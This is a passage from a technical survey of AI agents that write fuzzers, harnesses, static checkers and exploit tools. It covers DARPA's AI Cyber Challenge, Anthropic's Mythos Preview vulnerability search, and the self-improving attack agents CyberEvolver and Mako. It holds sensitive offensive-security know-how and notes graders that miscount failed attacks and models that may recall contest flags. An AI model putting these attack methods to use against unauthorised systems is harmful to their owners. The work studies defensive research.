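The best configuration beat the human-written generator on six libraries. Its lead ranged from 2% on ChocoPy to 148% on Commons Compress, a library that unpacks compressed files. The lead was statistically significant on four of the six. The lead on Rhino was 31%, because the agent had read the source code and included rarely used JavaScript constructs such as labelled statements.

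The exception was BCEL, a library for handling compiled Java programs, where all three configurations fell 54% below the human generator. The human author had used BCEL's own functions for building such programs. The agents wrote the files byte by byte, often got them wrong, and never found those functions in the source code they had been given.

Feedback on individual conditions added about \$5 to the cost of each generator but made little difference to final coverage. Coverage rose after the first version in 74% of the runs with this feedback, with a median gain of 11% or 12%. But Gentoo-Base, which had no such feedback, ended up with similar coverage. It had the highest coverage on three libraries, Gentoo-S on three and Gentoo-L on one.

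Even the more expensive generators cost little per input. Gentoo-Base's Rhino generators ran at about 112 inputs a second, or 1.2 million in three hours, so the model's share of the cost is less than a thousandth of a cent per input. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) makes the related point that counting the test cases a model writes would miss this kind of reuse.

### Is coverage guidance still needed?

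*Fuzzing with Agents? Generators Are All You Need* bases the claim in its title on a second comparison, in which each generator ran both with Zest's coverage guidance and with purely random choices. Guidance raised the coverage of the human-written generators by 40% on average, with a significant improvement on all seven libraries. For the agent-written generators, the average change was between −0.1% and +2.0%, depending on the configuration, and was not significant on any library.

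The contrast is real but smaller than those averages suggest. On Commons Compress, the human-written generator produced only unstructured random bytes, and guidance improved its coverage by 229%. If 40% is a simple average over seven libraries, the other six must average only 8% or 9%. On ChocoPy, where the human-written generator was good, guidance added 3%. So guidance seems to help weak generators much more than strong ones, whoever wrote them. CSmith did not use coverage guidance 15 years ago.

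The human generators were also weak baselines. Those for BCEL and Rhino came from the Zest work, where an author spent under two hours on each and didn't try to make the inputs semantically valid, because guidance was supposed to handle that. Matching two hours of an expert's work for \$7.54 is a good result, but it doesn't show that agents can replace three years of such work, since nobody has yet compared an agent's generator with one like CSmith.

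Guidance may still have produced a small but steady gain, even though the difference was not significant. The five runs per library used five different agent-written generators, and the variation in their quality could easily have hidden such a gain. The averages suggest that any gain in coverage is slight, at least within three hours.

The kind of guidance that the experiment removed matters more for the title's claim. Zest mutates only the generator's stream of choices, so unlike a fuzzer such as AFL, which mutates the finished file, it can never produce a file that the generator's code rules out. Gentoo's result has no bearing on whether mutating finished files is still worthwhile. The experiment also didn't remove coverage information entirely, because Gentoo-S and Gentoo-L used branch counts to rewrite the generator between trial sessions. In those two configurations, some of the guidance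 moved from the fuzzing stage to the writing stage.

### Coverage and bugs

Vikram and Padhye counted branches rather than bugs, a limitation they acknowledge. A generator can find many bugs while barely increasing branch coverage. Yang and colleagues expected CSmith to reach parts of the compilers that existing tests had missed. But when they added 10,000 of its programs to the test suite of GCC, a major C compiler, branch coverage rose only from 46.26% to 47.11%, and it rose even less for the compiler Clang. CSmith was finding hundreds of bugs in code that the compilers' own tests already ran, because it combined language features in ways those tests didn't.

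Agents' generators may find more bugs than their coverage suggests if they produce unusual combinations. Guidance may also help find bugs even where it adds no coverage. In the Zest experiments, guidance almost always found two bugs that random sampling rarely hit, although those generators were weak and guidance raised their coverage as well. Running Gentoo's generators with and without guidance on libraries with known bugs would settle much of this, but no such experiment seems to have been published, nor any independent replication of Gentoo.

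### What a generator leaves out

A generator reflects its author's beliefs about what the program accepts. If an agent misreads the source and concludes that inputs can't contain some feature, hours of fuzzing won't reveal the mistake, because the generator can't produce the input that would expose it. Coverage reports can help when the feature has its own code, which will show up as never run, but not when the missing input would run code that other inputs already run, only with a new value.

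Some of Gentoo's generators had gaps of this sort. One ChocoPy generator made every method return a constant of the right type, never a longer expression. The agents' ChocoPy generators also used a fixed set of class-name pairs, while the human-written one kept a list of the classes it had declared and built new ones on top of them.

Correct beliefs can also create blind spots. One revision of a generator for Commons Compress raised coverage by 88%, partly because the generator began to keep a position field within the size of the data, where previously the library had been rejecting the files. But a generator that always follows this rule never tests how the library handles a file that breaks it, and an attacker can supply such a file. For security work, a generator should probably break its own rules sometimes, preferably one at a time so that the rest of the file still passes the library's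 checks.

A generator may almost never produce some of the inputs it is capable of producing. For example, if it starts with a coin flip between one simple statement and a group of 100 complex ones, the simple statement appears half the time and each complex one 0.5% of the time. *Helping Generative Fuzzers Avoid Looking Only Where the Light is Good* discusses remedies such as weighting each choice by the number of possibilities it leads to, which requires knowing that number.

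Feedback can also push an agent towards a narrower generator. In three of five runs on Closure, a JavaScript compiler, the agent in Gentoo-S saw that no input reached the highest-scoring conditions. It responded by making the generated programs shorter and safer so that more would compile, but coverage fell.

### Rival approaches

The system most similar to Gentoo, *ELFuzz* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025), keeps the conventional fuzzer. ELFuzz starts with a program that emits random text and has a small model, CodeLlama-13B, rewrite parts of it. Each of 50 rounds produces 200 variants and keeps the ten that together cover the most lines of the target program. The selection therefore depends on which lines each variant covers, as well as how many. For example, if one variant covers lines 1 to 60 of a 100-line program and another covers lines 41 to 100, each covers only 60 lines, but together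 they cover all 100.

The finished generators then run for ten minutes, and their output becomes the seeds for 24 hours of fuzzing with AFL++, a successor to AFL that mutates the files directly. To count bugs, Chen and colleagues undid old security fixes in three programs, and ELFuzz's seeds triggered up to 216.7% more of the restored bugs than the best rival's. In 14 days of fuzzing cvc5, a program that solves logical formulas, ELFuzz also found five new bugs, three of them exploitable. ELFuzz took roughly 20 to 55 hours to create a generator, while Gentoo had a limit of one hour, but ELFuzz used a far weaker model. All the bug-finding experiments used AFL++, so it's unclear how many of these bugs the generators would have found without it.

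G2FUZZ, the system in *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (2025), works on binary files. A language model writes a separate generator for each feature of a format, then combines features, and the fuzzer AFL++ mutates the results. The system calls the model again only when AFL++ stops making progress. *Mut4All* (2025) instead uses models to write mutators, small programs that make sensible changes to an existing test program. It produced 722 mutators from 1,000 old bug reports for Rust and C++ compilers, at about \$0.08 each, and the resulting fuzzer led to 96 bug reports.

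Some recent work on compilers relies more heavily on coverage. *GapForge* (2026) finds large source files that tests barely cover and aims new test programs at specific uncovered regions. Reaching these regions often requires specific compiler settings as well as the right program, so a generator that writes only programs would miss many of them. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) starts from features that appeared in past bugs and has a model write programs that combine them. In 72 hours, it produced 122 bug reports on GCC and LLVM, of which developers confirmed 106. It also beat five other fuzzers on coverage and distinct crashes.

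Some practical evidence also supports fuzzing without coverage guidance. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) describes having agents write a fuzzer for ptxas, a closed-source NVIDIA compiler, without reading any of the code himself. The fuzzer used no coverage information, and in three days it found 40 programs that ptxas compiled wrongly, some of them probably because of the same bug. After each find, an agent changed the fuzzer so that it wouldn't keep hitting the same fault. A similar project on LLVM in January, using an older model, had taken weeks and found five bugs.

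When the fuzzers began finding bugs more slowly, Lebar tried asking agents to read LLVM's source code. The agents reported a plausible bug every four minutes in one part of it and almost two a minute in another, at a cost of more than \$10,000 in a few hours. These bugs were less serious on average, and some weren't bugs at all, whereas the fuzzer had demonstrated every error it reported. But one was a severe fault in how LLVM handles data shared between threads, which a fuzzer would have had great trouble finding. Lebar concludes that with enough money he would skip the fuzzer next time. A few days later, he estimated that a newer model had cut the cost per serious bug to perhaps a fifth. He couldn't use the same method on ptxas because he had no source code to give the agents.

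In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) deliberately use no generator. Their agents study an old bug, look for other places where the same mistake might occur, and write a small test program for each suspicion. In about a month on Chrome's V8 engine, the agents found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates. V8 is already heavily fuzzed, and many of its remaining faults are logic bugs, which often give a fuzzer no signal that it is getting close. A better generator wouldn't supply that signal. But the approach is expensive, and Park and Yun could afford to process only about 750 of the 3,146 old bugs they had collected.

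## Writing harnesses, fuzzers and checkers, and what they find

Gentoo's agents had to write only the generator because they received a harness and a working fuzzer, but most code comes with neither. Agents now also write harnesses, scripts that supply inputs to a fuzzer while it runs, conditions that steer a fuzzer towards suspect code, and checkers that look for a fault without running the program normally. It is less clear how many of the resulting bugs an agent would have found just by reading the code.

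### Harnesses

To write a harness, an agent starts with a function and the surrounding code. It has to work out what arguments the function takes, what to set up before the call and what to clean up afterwards.

By 2024, Google was already using language models to write harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, its service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. *Leveling up fuzzing* (2024) describes a vulnerability that had probably existed for two decades and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found. A model-written harness also exposed a bug in cJSON, a JSON library, in a function that already had a human-written harness. The same code can behave differently under other settings, which the human-written harness may never have tried.

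*Orion* (Bazalii and Fleischer, 2025) describes a later system that uses GPT-4.1 to automate most of a human analyst's routine. Orion ranks a library's functions by how likely they are to contain a memory error, then writes scripts that produce sample inputs for the top candidates. An agent lists what each function requires from its surroundings and what it changes, then matches the two lists to find which functions have to run first and which ones clean up. Another agent uses this information to write the harness and repairs it until it compiles.

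The matching step is where Orion does worst. Suppose the "HI!" parser needs a setup call that creates a colour table. A harness that leaves out the call will compile, then crash on the first valid file. AddressSanitizer will correctly report an invalid memory access, but the fault is in the harness, and a program that uses the parser properly would never trigger it. Orion's harnesses always called the right function, but they handled such dependencies correctly only 67.7% of the time. The figure was 48.3% for the open-source library clib and 27.3% for a proprietary NVIDIA driver. (Other language models did the grading, by comparing the harnesses with reference answers written by people.)

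Orion therefore has an agent that investigates each crash. It writes a minimal program that should cause the same failure, runs it against the library and discards crashes that come from the harness. In a trial on 12 top-ranked functions from clib and a second library, Orion found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, both in clib. Bazalii and Fleischer estimate that it took 49 minutes to write harnesses that would take a person about two weeks, although the two-week figure is roughly based on internal data on similar work.

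A harness can also fail silently, by never creating the conditions for a bug. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. A size check was reversed, so the system reused a buffer when it was too small instead of when it was large enough. A harness would have to vary the buffer sizes and control the size and number of incoming network messages to expose this. An agent found the mistake by reading the code. It had survived from September 2023 to March 2026, though it is obvious to anyone who reads the line with the right question in mind.

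In another XNU case, the agent suspected that a complex network protocol could make the system use memory it had already released. Ready-made software for the protocol wasn't flexible enough to put the system into the necessary state, so the agent wrote its own implementation of one side of the protocol and confirmed the bug, which was more than a decade old.

### Scripts that feed a running fuzzer

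DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether autonomous systems could find and repair vulnerabilities. The winning system included an agent called DeepGenerator, which writes Python scripts that produce test inputs. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe its work roughly as follows:

1. One agent reads the harness, follows it into the program's source code and infers the input format. It then writes scripts that produce inputs in that format.
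2. If the task is to check a recent change to the code, a second agent lists suspicious places in the change and writes a script aimed at them.
3. An engine runs all the scripts in a loop and sends their output to fuzzers that are already running. The fuzzers try these inputs alongside their own mutants.
4. A "self-evolving" agent measures the scripts on criteria such as coverage and error rate. It asks the model for new strategies and writes further scripts.

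For the toy image format, a script from step 1 might compute the checksum before filling in the pixels. The parser would then reject almost every file, and the low coverage would give the agent in step 4 a reason to write a better version. If a programmer had just changed how the decoder handles the width, a script from step 2 could mostly generate files with very small or very large widths.

The scripts don't have to be especially good, because the fuzzers discard unproductive inputs and mutate the promising ones. Mutation can also break rules that a script always follows, which Gentoo's generators could not do by themselves. But as with Gentoo, coverage and error rate don't show how many bugs a script will find.

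In the Java part of the system, DeepGenerator mostly supplied starting inputs because time was short before the competition. Kim and colleagues compared ten-minute fuzzing sessions with and without these inputs. The inputs raised coverage by about 2,952% at most, and by more than 40% in over a fifth of the projects, so the typical gain was probably below 40%. Such short sessions also favor the starting inputs, since a fuzzer without them has little time to catch up.

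### Results of the AI Cyber Challenge

Seven teams reached the final, which started in June 2025. The organisers planted 70 vulnerabilities in real open-source projects and set 55 tasks. Each system had six hours to examine a code change or 12 hours to examine a whole codebase. Most tasks came with harnesses, but the systems had to write their own for five. Each team could spend up to \$85,000 on cloud computing and \$50,000 on language models. Teams earned points for proofs of concept and repairs, for judging other bug reports correctly, and for linking these together.

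| Team | Score | Vulnerabilities found | Spent on models | Spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (ATLANTIS) | 392.8 | 43 | \$29,400 | \$73,900 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | \$21,100 | \$18,500 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | \$11,500 | \$20,300 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | \$12,200 | \$63,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | \$2,900 | \$54,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | \$1,100 | \$38,700 |
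| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | \$700 | \$7,100 |

Kim and colleagues, who are Team Atlanta, see a clear correlation between spending and performance. The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, doesn't fit that pattern well for finding vulnerabilities. It found only two fewer than the winners and spent about a twenty-seventh as much on models. It placed sixth mainly because it earned few points for repairs. The comparison is imperfect because Team Atlanta had set aside about a quarter of its model budget for repairs. Still, it suggests that a team could find most of the vulnerabilities that were findable in 2025 with a lot of computing and very little help from models.

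DeepGenerator's contribution is unclear from the winners' own records. ATLANTIS produced 1,003 proofs of concept, of which 118 passed verification. The two modules that included DeepGenerator accounted for 28% of these, and a third module, which combined six other ways of generating inputs, accounted for 71%. However, the logs are incomplete, and many of the 118 must be duplicates because the team found only 43 vulnerabilities.

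Bajaj and colleagues report that the finalists' systems also found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the real projects. The systems used mid-2025 models, such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Conditions that steer a fuzzer

In *directed fuzzing*, the user specifies a program state that would reveal a fault, such as an array index past the end of the array, and the fuzzer searches for an input that produces that state. Many directed fuzzers favour inputs that get closer to the suspect code in the control-flow graph. This doesn't help if a hundred routes are equally close and only one leads to the fault.

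*Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has an agent write intermediate milestones for a fuzzer. It takes the program's source code and the target state, and returns the same program with extra conditions that each stop a run that can no longer reach the target. The conditions also count as new branches, so the fuzzer can detect when an input has passed one.

One of their examples is an old fault in libpng, a library for PNG images. An image triggers the fault only if its palette (an optional list of colours) is too large. The library handles each part of a PNG file in a separate branch of one loop, and all the branches are equally far from the fault. The agent first added a condition just before the faulty function to reject images without a palette. This saved no time because the library already had almost the same check there. The agent then moved the condition to the end of the loop, and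 finally into the branch that handles picture data, because a palette must come before the picture data in a valid file. The three added lines cut the average time the fuzzer AFLGo needed to trigger the fault from 20 hours to 2.5.

A wrong condition could be worse than none, because it could reject the very inputs that trigger the fault. Let $\psi(x)$ be true if input $x$ reaches the target state, and $\varphi(x)$ be true if it passes the agent's condition. The condition is safe if

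$$\psi(x) \Rightarrow \varphi(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

To test this, Locus uses *symbolic execution*, which treats the input as an unknown and works out what values would send the program down a given path. It searches for an input that reaches the fault but fails the condition. If there is one, the agent has to try again. Failing to find one isn't a proof, since the search can't cover every path in a reasonable time. (One of the paper's formal definitions has the implication backwards. As printed, a program that rejected every input would qualify.)

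Zhu and colleagues tested Locus with eight fuzzers on 28 known vulnerabilities and report an average speedup of 41.6 times. A few very large gains dominate that average. For AFL++, the average speedup was 15.3 times, but the median was only 2.1. On one vulnerability, the time fell from almost two hours to 24 seconds. For SelectFuzz, the average was 214 times and the median 2.9. Doubling a fuzzer's speed is still useful, but Locus also needs about eight to 23 minutes to prepare each program, so it wastes time on faults that a fuzzer would find in a minute or two. Some runs also became slower. For example, AFLGo's average time on one PHP fault rose from 99 seconds to 203.

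An agent can also steer a fuzzer without writing any conditions. Bajaj and colleagues had an agent read the Linux kernel, identify groups of functions that affect one another, and tell the fuzzer syzkaller to concentrate on them. Their work on the kernel led to about 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the bugs have received official vulnerability numbers. One bug had gone undetected through four years of continuous fuzzing. It occurred only when two threads ran in a particular order, and coverage showed no progress until the order was right. The fuzzer found it by making many attempts on functions the agent had chosen.

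### Checkers

A *static checker* examines code without running it. An agent writes one from a description or an example of a fault, as a query or a small program that flags every place with the same pattern. Bazalii and Fleischer cite KNighter, a system in which a language model writes such checkers. Like an input generator, a checker costs money to write but little to reuse, and it can scan each new version of a codebase.

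It is hard to decide how specific the pattern should be. Park and Yun describe two bugs in V8 as an example. One of V8's compilers kept a count in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a number above 65,535, although the count could go higher. Another had the same bug in unrelated code. A checker that described the first bug precisely would miss the second, while one loose enough to match both would probably flag a lot of harmless code. Park and Yun's agent found the second bug by reasoning about why the first had happened.

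Agents can also write a checker for a single suspected vulnerability. Bajaj and colleagues did this for Windows drivers, which mostly come without source code. Their agents read approximate C code produced by a decompiler and suggested vulnerabilities, most of which weren't real. For each suggestion, an agent then wrote a script for angr, a program-analysis toolkit, that used symbolic execution to test whether the fault was possible. This ruled out many suggestions in which the agent had overlooked a safety check in another function.

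The scripts followed at most three layers of function calls, because symbolic execution quickly becomes impractical on larger pieces of code. They could therefore miss a safety check further away. The agents also tried to write an input that would trigger each fault. This rarely worked, but when it did, the vulnerability was very likely to be real. People still had to review what remained.

### Mythos Preview's search with a general scaffold

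Anthropic's best-known results from 2026 used Claude Code, a general coding agent, as the scaffold rather than any of these purpose-built systems. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the model in a container with a project's source code and a runnable copy of the program. They gave it a single paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability.

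Before the search, Claude rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Many agents then worked in parallel, each starting from a different file. A typical agent read the code, guessed where a bug might be and ran the program to check, sometimes with a debugger or extra debugging code. It then either submitted a bug report with a proof of concept or reported that it had found nothing. A final agent filtered out bugs that were real but unimportant.

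Anthropic also tests its models on about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It grades the worst crash in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program executes next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview reached tier 1 or 2 in 595 cases, more than twice as many as either of the other models. It reached tier 3 or 4 in a handful of cases and tier 5 on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic didn't report adding any special tools, so the difference came from a better model.

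About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under \$20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let a remote attacker crash the machine. The run that found this bug cost less than \$50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about \$10,000. One vulnerability they found was 16 years old and appears only when a single video frame has tens of thousands of slices, while frames in real video have a handful. Ordinary files run the same code without triggering the bug, so code coverage does little to steer a coverage-guided fuzzer toward adding more slices.

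Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities. Professional reviewers examined 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, which is some evidence that the reports were good.

By October 2026, Anthropic (2026) was offering two models newer than Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, to security professionals who qualify for its verification programme. No comparable crash counts for them seem to be public, so the April numbers probably understate what current models can do. The best recent evidence comes from systems in regular use, such as the scanning service that sent radare2's maintainer 372 reports with no false positives.

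### Six months of fuzzing and reading on V8

Google's comparison of BigSleep and Fuzzilli covers April to September 2026. Both systems look for bugs in new V8 code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. BigSleep runs once a day, reads the latest changes and writes a proof of concept for each bug it suspects. Groß counted their reports in Chrome's public bug tracker, and which system did better depends on what one counts.

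| | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep's lead in the first row includes many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's lead in the second row is partly due to duplicates, because a single bug can crash V8 in slightly different ways and the reporting software may file each crash as a new bug. The last row, which also leaves out reports of behaviour that turned out to be intended, is the fairest comparison, and Groß calls it roughly a tie.

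The 25% overlap counts only bugs that both systems reported. It may be lower than the 60% in the dedicated experiments partly because engineers sometimes fix a bug that one system has reported before the other finds it. Groß doesn't compare cost per bug, because neither system has been tuned for it.

Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that people have refined for JavaScript engines, so its results don't show that a fuzzer an agent wrote in an hour would find the same bugs.

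### Tool-making or reading?

We can't tell from these totals how many bugs the agents would have missed without writing tools. Mythos Preview could have written a script, or even a fuzzer, during any run, and the totals for OpenBSD and FFmpeg don't separate runs where it did so from runs where it mostly read code. A few experiments do isolate part of the effect of writing tools.

The Locus experiment is the cleanest because it ran the same fuzzers with and without the agent's conditions, but it measures only how fast a fuzzer reaches a fault that someone has already specified. The DeepGenerator comparison has a similar design but measures coverage, not bugs. Google's cJSON result is a natural experiment with one data point, in which a new bug appeared when the harness changed and the function stayed the same.

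Kim and colleagues ran a more informative test on 42 vulnerabilities in Java programs. Conventional fuzzing, with more than 100 processor cores and eight hours per harness, reached the dangerous operation in 31 cases but triggered the fault in only 15. For the other 16, the team gave a model the relevant source code, the input that had reached the operation and a record of the function calls along the way. The model didn't have to write a tool. It wrote new inputs, which a fuzzer mutated further, and together they triggered 13 of the 16 faults, six of them with only one query to the model. It isn't clear how well the model would have done without the fuzzer's inputs.

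Park and Yun varied the scaffold and the hints. With a budget of about \$1,000 at the highest effort setting, a single agent found eight bugs, while a pipeline of four specialised agents found three. When both got 100 old bugs to learn from, the pipeline found nine and the single agent eight, but the pipeline cost 2.4 times as much. Without old bugs, the pipeline found at most one bug per \$1,000, compared with two to four when it had them. Knowing what kind of mistake to look for seems to help a lot. The scaffold may matter less, but the numbers are very small. When Park and Yun repeated the search for 21 of the bugs, the best configuration succeeded in only 32 of 105 attempts, so a difference of one or two bugs is almost meaningless. Every version could write and run test programs, so the experiment can't measure how much that ability helps.

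A direct test would give one model the same programs and budget under four conditions. The model could only read the code in the first, also run the program on individual inputs in the second, use existing fuzzers and harnesses in the third, and write its own in the fourth. The difference in results between the last two would show how much writing tools helps. In the third condition, the model would need a fixed list of tools instead of a shell, so that it couldn't write new scripts. No one seems to have published such an experiment on finding vulnerabilities.

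Until someone runs it, the individual cases are the best guide. Reading the code was enough to find the reversed size check in XNU, which a fuzzer would have struggled to find. Confirming the protocol bug required a custom program. For the race between two threads in Linux, the agent narrowed the search by reading but needed an existing fuzzer to get the timing right. Better models will probably find more bugs by reading alone, but they will still need tools when a bug depends on timing, a long exchange with another program or a very large number of attempts.

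## Security agents that extend their own attack tools

Some security agents find faults and also attack running programs. Two systems from 2026 also change themselves when an attack fails. CyberEvolver rewrites its scaffold to suit each target, starting from the original version each time. Mako creates a new tool in response to a failure and keeps the tool.

### Varied targets and planted flags

Fan and colleagues, who built CyberEvolver, argue that security suits such agents because targets differ so much. A better text-search tool helps in almost any software project, but two websites with the same kind of vulnerability may need different tools and different reasoning about their defences. Nobody can prepare all of those tools in advance. (The same variety could make a saved tool useless on the next target, which is a problem for Mako.)

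An attack's success is also easy to check. Whoever sets up a practice target can plant a *flag* in it, a secret string that an attacker can read only by breaking in. If the agent produces the string, the attack worked. A software repair is harder to judge because it can pass every test and still be wrong.

Capturing a flag is a good admission test for a new tool because it requires no judge and covers the whole attack. A tool that only reports that a site looks vulnerable will fail. Voyager's admission test relied on GPT-4's judgment, and LATM's relied on three worked examples.

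CVE-Bench shows how a benchmark without flags can count failed attacks as successes. It has 40 web applications with real vulnerabilities, and its graders look for the effects of an attack. One early grader searched the database logs for a particular command, but a command can appear in the logs without having run. Fan and colleagues cite an audit that found this could inflate results by 32.5%. In some WordPress tasks, the grader compared the site with a snapshot taken before WordPress had finished setting up, so changes made during setup could count as a successful attack.

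Flags are a better test when they are new, because many contest problems have published solutions and a model may remember the flag. Fan and colleagues checked their successful runs for this and found that the agents had generally worked out the answer. Mako avoids the problem by planting a new random 128-bit flag each time it builds a target, so the chance of guessing it is $2^{-128}$.

A flag doesn't indicate why an attack failed or whether a successful tool would work on any other target. Real websites also have no flag unless the owner plants one.

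### How CyberEvolver revises itself

CyberEvolver, published in May 2026, starts from a minimal agent based on mini-SWE-agent. It can edit four parts of the scaffold, which Fan and colleagues call layers, and each corresponds to a particular kind of failure.

| Layer | Example of a failure it can fix |
|---|---|
| Strategy prompt | The agent attacks before it has surveyed the target |
| Rules for using the shell | Wrong quotation marks make the shell alter a command before running it |
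| Filter on what the model sees | Terminal formatting codes flood the model's input |
| Skill library | The agent knows only half of a technique |

After a failed attack, CyberEvolver diagnoses the failure, revises the agent and attacks again, as outlined earlier. The condensed log keeps critical details such as version numbers and error messages word for word. The diagnosis lists the facts the run established, ranks the agent's weaknesses with their likely causes, and gives a progress score from 0 to 100. A model then writes three variants of the agent, working layer by layer and skipping any layer where it finds nothing to improve. The process ends as soon as a variant gets the flag. If they all fail, the two with the highest scores become the parents of the next round.

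The limit is 16 runs per target: one by the original agent, three by its first variants, and six in each of two further rounds. The progress score is only a model's estimate, so CyberEvolver uses it to rank variants and ignores how far apart their scores are.

Here are the results with the model Kimi-K2.5 on 192 problems from university hacking contests:

| Agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original agent, one attempt | 30.4% |
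| Original agent, 4 attempts | 38.6% |
| Original agent, 16 attempts | 39.6% |
| Agent that keeps written notes on each target, 16 attempts | 43.2% |
| CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts | 54.7% |

Fan and colleagues tested four models on four sets of tasks. On average, CyberEvolver's solve rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than the original agent's rate in 16 attempts. The gains ranged from 5.0 to 39.3 points, with a median of about 10. The largest came from a set of only 33 targets, where the number solved rose from 8 to 21.

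Sixteen independent attempts are a weak baseline because no attempt can learn from another. The agent with written notes is a fairer comparison. It gained 3.6 points over the original agent on the contest problems, while CyberEvolver gained 15.1, so remembering the target probably explains only part of CyberEvolver's improvement. Which part of CyberEvolver matters most is less clear. The success rate fell from 37.5% to 27.5% without the layers, 30.0% without the search over variants and 32.5% without the diagnosis. If these tests used the 40 CVE-Bench targets, which would fit the percentages, the drops amount to four, three and two targets.

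CyberEvolver's success is also weak evidence for keeping executable tools, because its skill library holds only written instructions with short snippets of code. Fan and colleagues left executable tools out because, they argue, an exploit script seldom fits a second target and a packaged tool hides why it failed.

Researchers adapted HGM, a method for self-improving coding agents, to CVE-Bench. Of its 69 variants, 50 changed the agent's tool files, mostly by adding wrappers around commands the agent could already run from its shell. The best variant solved 20.0% of the targets, no more than the original agent had in 16 attempts. Live-SWE-agent's scripts had also duplicated ordinary commands, but they gave the model clearer feedback. HGM's wrappers hid the exact command and its options, so the model had less information when something failed.

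*PenForge* (2026) describes a simpler way to adapt to a target. A planner surveys a web application, then builds a specialised agent for the most promising vulnerability. If that agent fails, the planner builds another for the next candidate.

### How Mako turns a failure into a tool

Mako is a security agent from LaunchSafe, a company that sells automated security testing. *Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) reports the agent's results on 104 small web applications that XBOW, another security company, published as a test suite. The applications cover 26 types of vulnerability at three levels of difficulty.

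Mako first attacks an application with the tools it has. If it fails, a second process reads the record of tool calls, looks for the cause of the failure, and writes a new tool or improves an old one. The tool must then extract a fresh flag from the running application by itself. If the tool succeeds, Mako adds it to the library and the whole agent tries again with another flag. This follows the earlier rule for growing a tool set, with flag extraction as the admission test $V$. Software outside the model searches every tool's raw output for the flag, so the agent can't pass by claiming success.

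By July 2026, Mako had about 180 tools, of which about 50 were new or improved, and had solved all 104 applications. Model usage cost \$478.99, or \$4.61 per application. Most of the work went to a cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took over only if the agent had used 70% of its turns without a confirmed finding. (A turn is one pass through the agent's loop.)

The 104 successful runs were short, with a median of seven turns, and were probably a tiny part of the work. They took about 1,100 turns in total. Narisetty and Kore estimate that the models produced about 9 million tokens of output, at about 100 per turn, which implies roughly 90,000 turns overall. Most of the \$479 therefore seems to have been spent on failed attempts and development.

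### The selection law

Narisetty and Kore found that the model often didn't choose a newly written tool. Filling the tool's description with words likely to appear in the target helped, as did making the tool a fallback inside a broader one that the model already used reliably.

They express this as a law. Suppose the library contains a tool that solves the target, and let $p$ be the probability that the agent chooses it on any given turn. The chance of success within $k$ turns is

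$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The agent always uses one turn and, with probability $1-p$, is then back where it started. The expected number of turns $E$ therefore satisfies $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, which gives $E = 1/p$.

| $p$ | Expected turns | Chance of success within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 93% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 40% |

Narisetty and Kore give a limit of 25 turns for these runs, but 11 of the successful runs they list took longer, up to 40 turns.

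In their best example, Mako failed to solve an application in 18 turns, then solved it in two after they improved the tool's description and what they call its "self-discovery", without adding new exploit logic. This fits the law, but they compare only one run before the change with one after, and they acknowledge that Mako sometimes solves an application in one run and fails in the next.

The eight hardest applications took a median of two turns, compared with about seven for the rest, because each had a purpose-built tool. The agent needed one turn to use the tool and one to report the result.

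The law holds $p$ constant, but an agent usually has to learn something about a target before it can recognise the right tool. More importantly, Narisetty and Kore describe $p$ as a property of the library, but it also depends on the model and the scaffold. In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents open a relevant skill, a set of written instructions that the agent initially knows only by name and short description. With the same skills and scaffold, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97.2% of runs and Kimi-K2.6 in 33.7%. Under a different scaffold, Kimi-K2.6 reached 70.6%.

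### Is capability scarcer than reasoning?

Narisetty and Kore conclude that "capability, not reasoning, is what is scarce", where capability means having the right tool and being able to find it. Some evidence supports this. A cheap model did most of the work, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo scheduled meetings perfectly with functions that GPT-4 had written. Mako failed on one application until it had a tool that could get a command's output back from the target, and better login handling unblocked a family of applications.

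But a person or a model had to work out why each attack failed and write code that would succeed. The tool stores the result of that reasoning. If an application takes a long development effort and then two turns, reasoning may well have been the scarce part during development.

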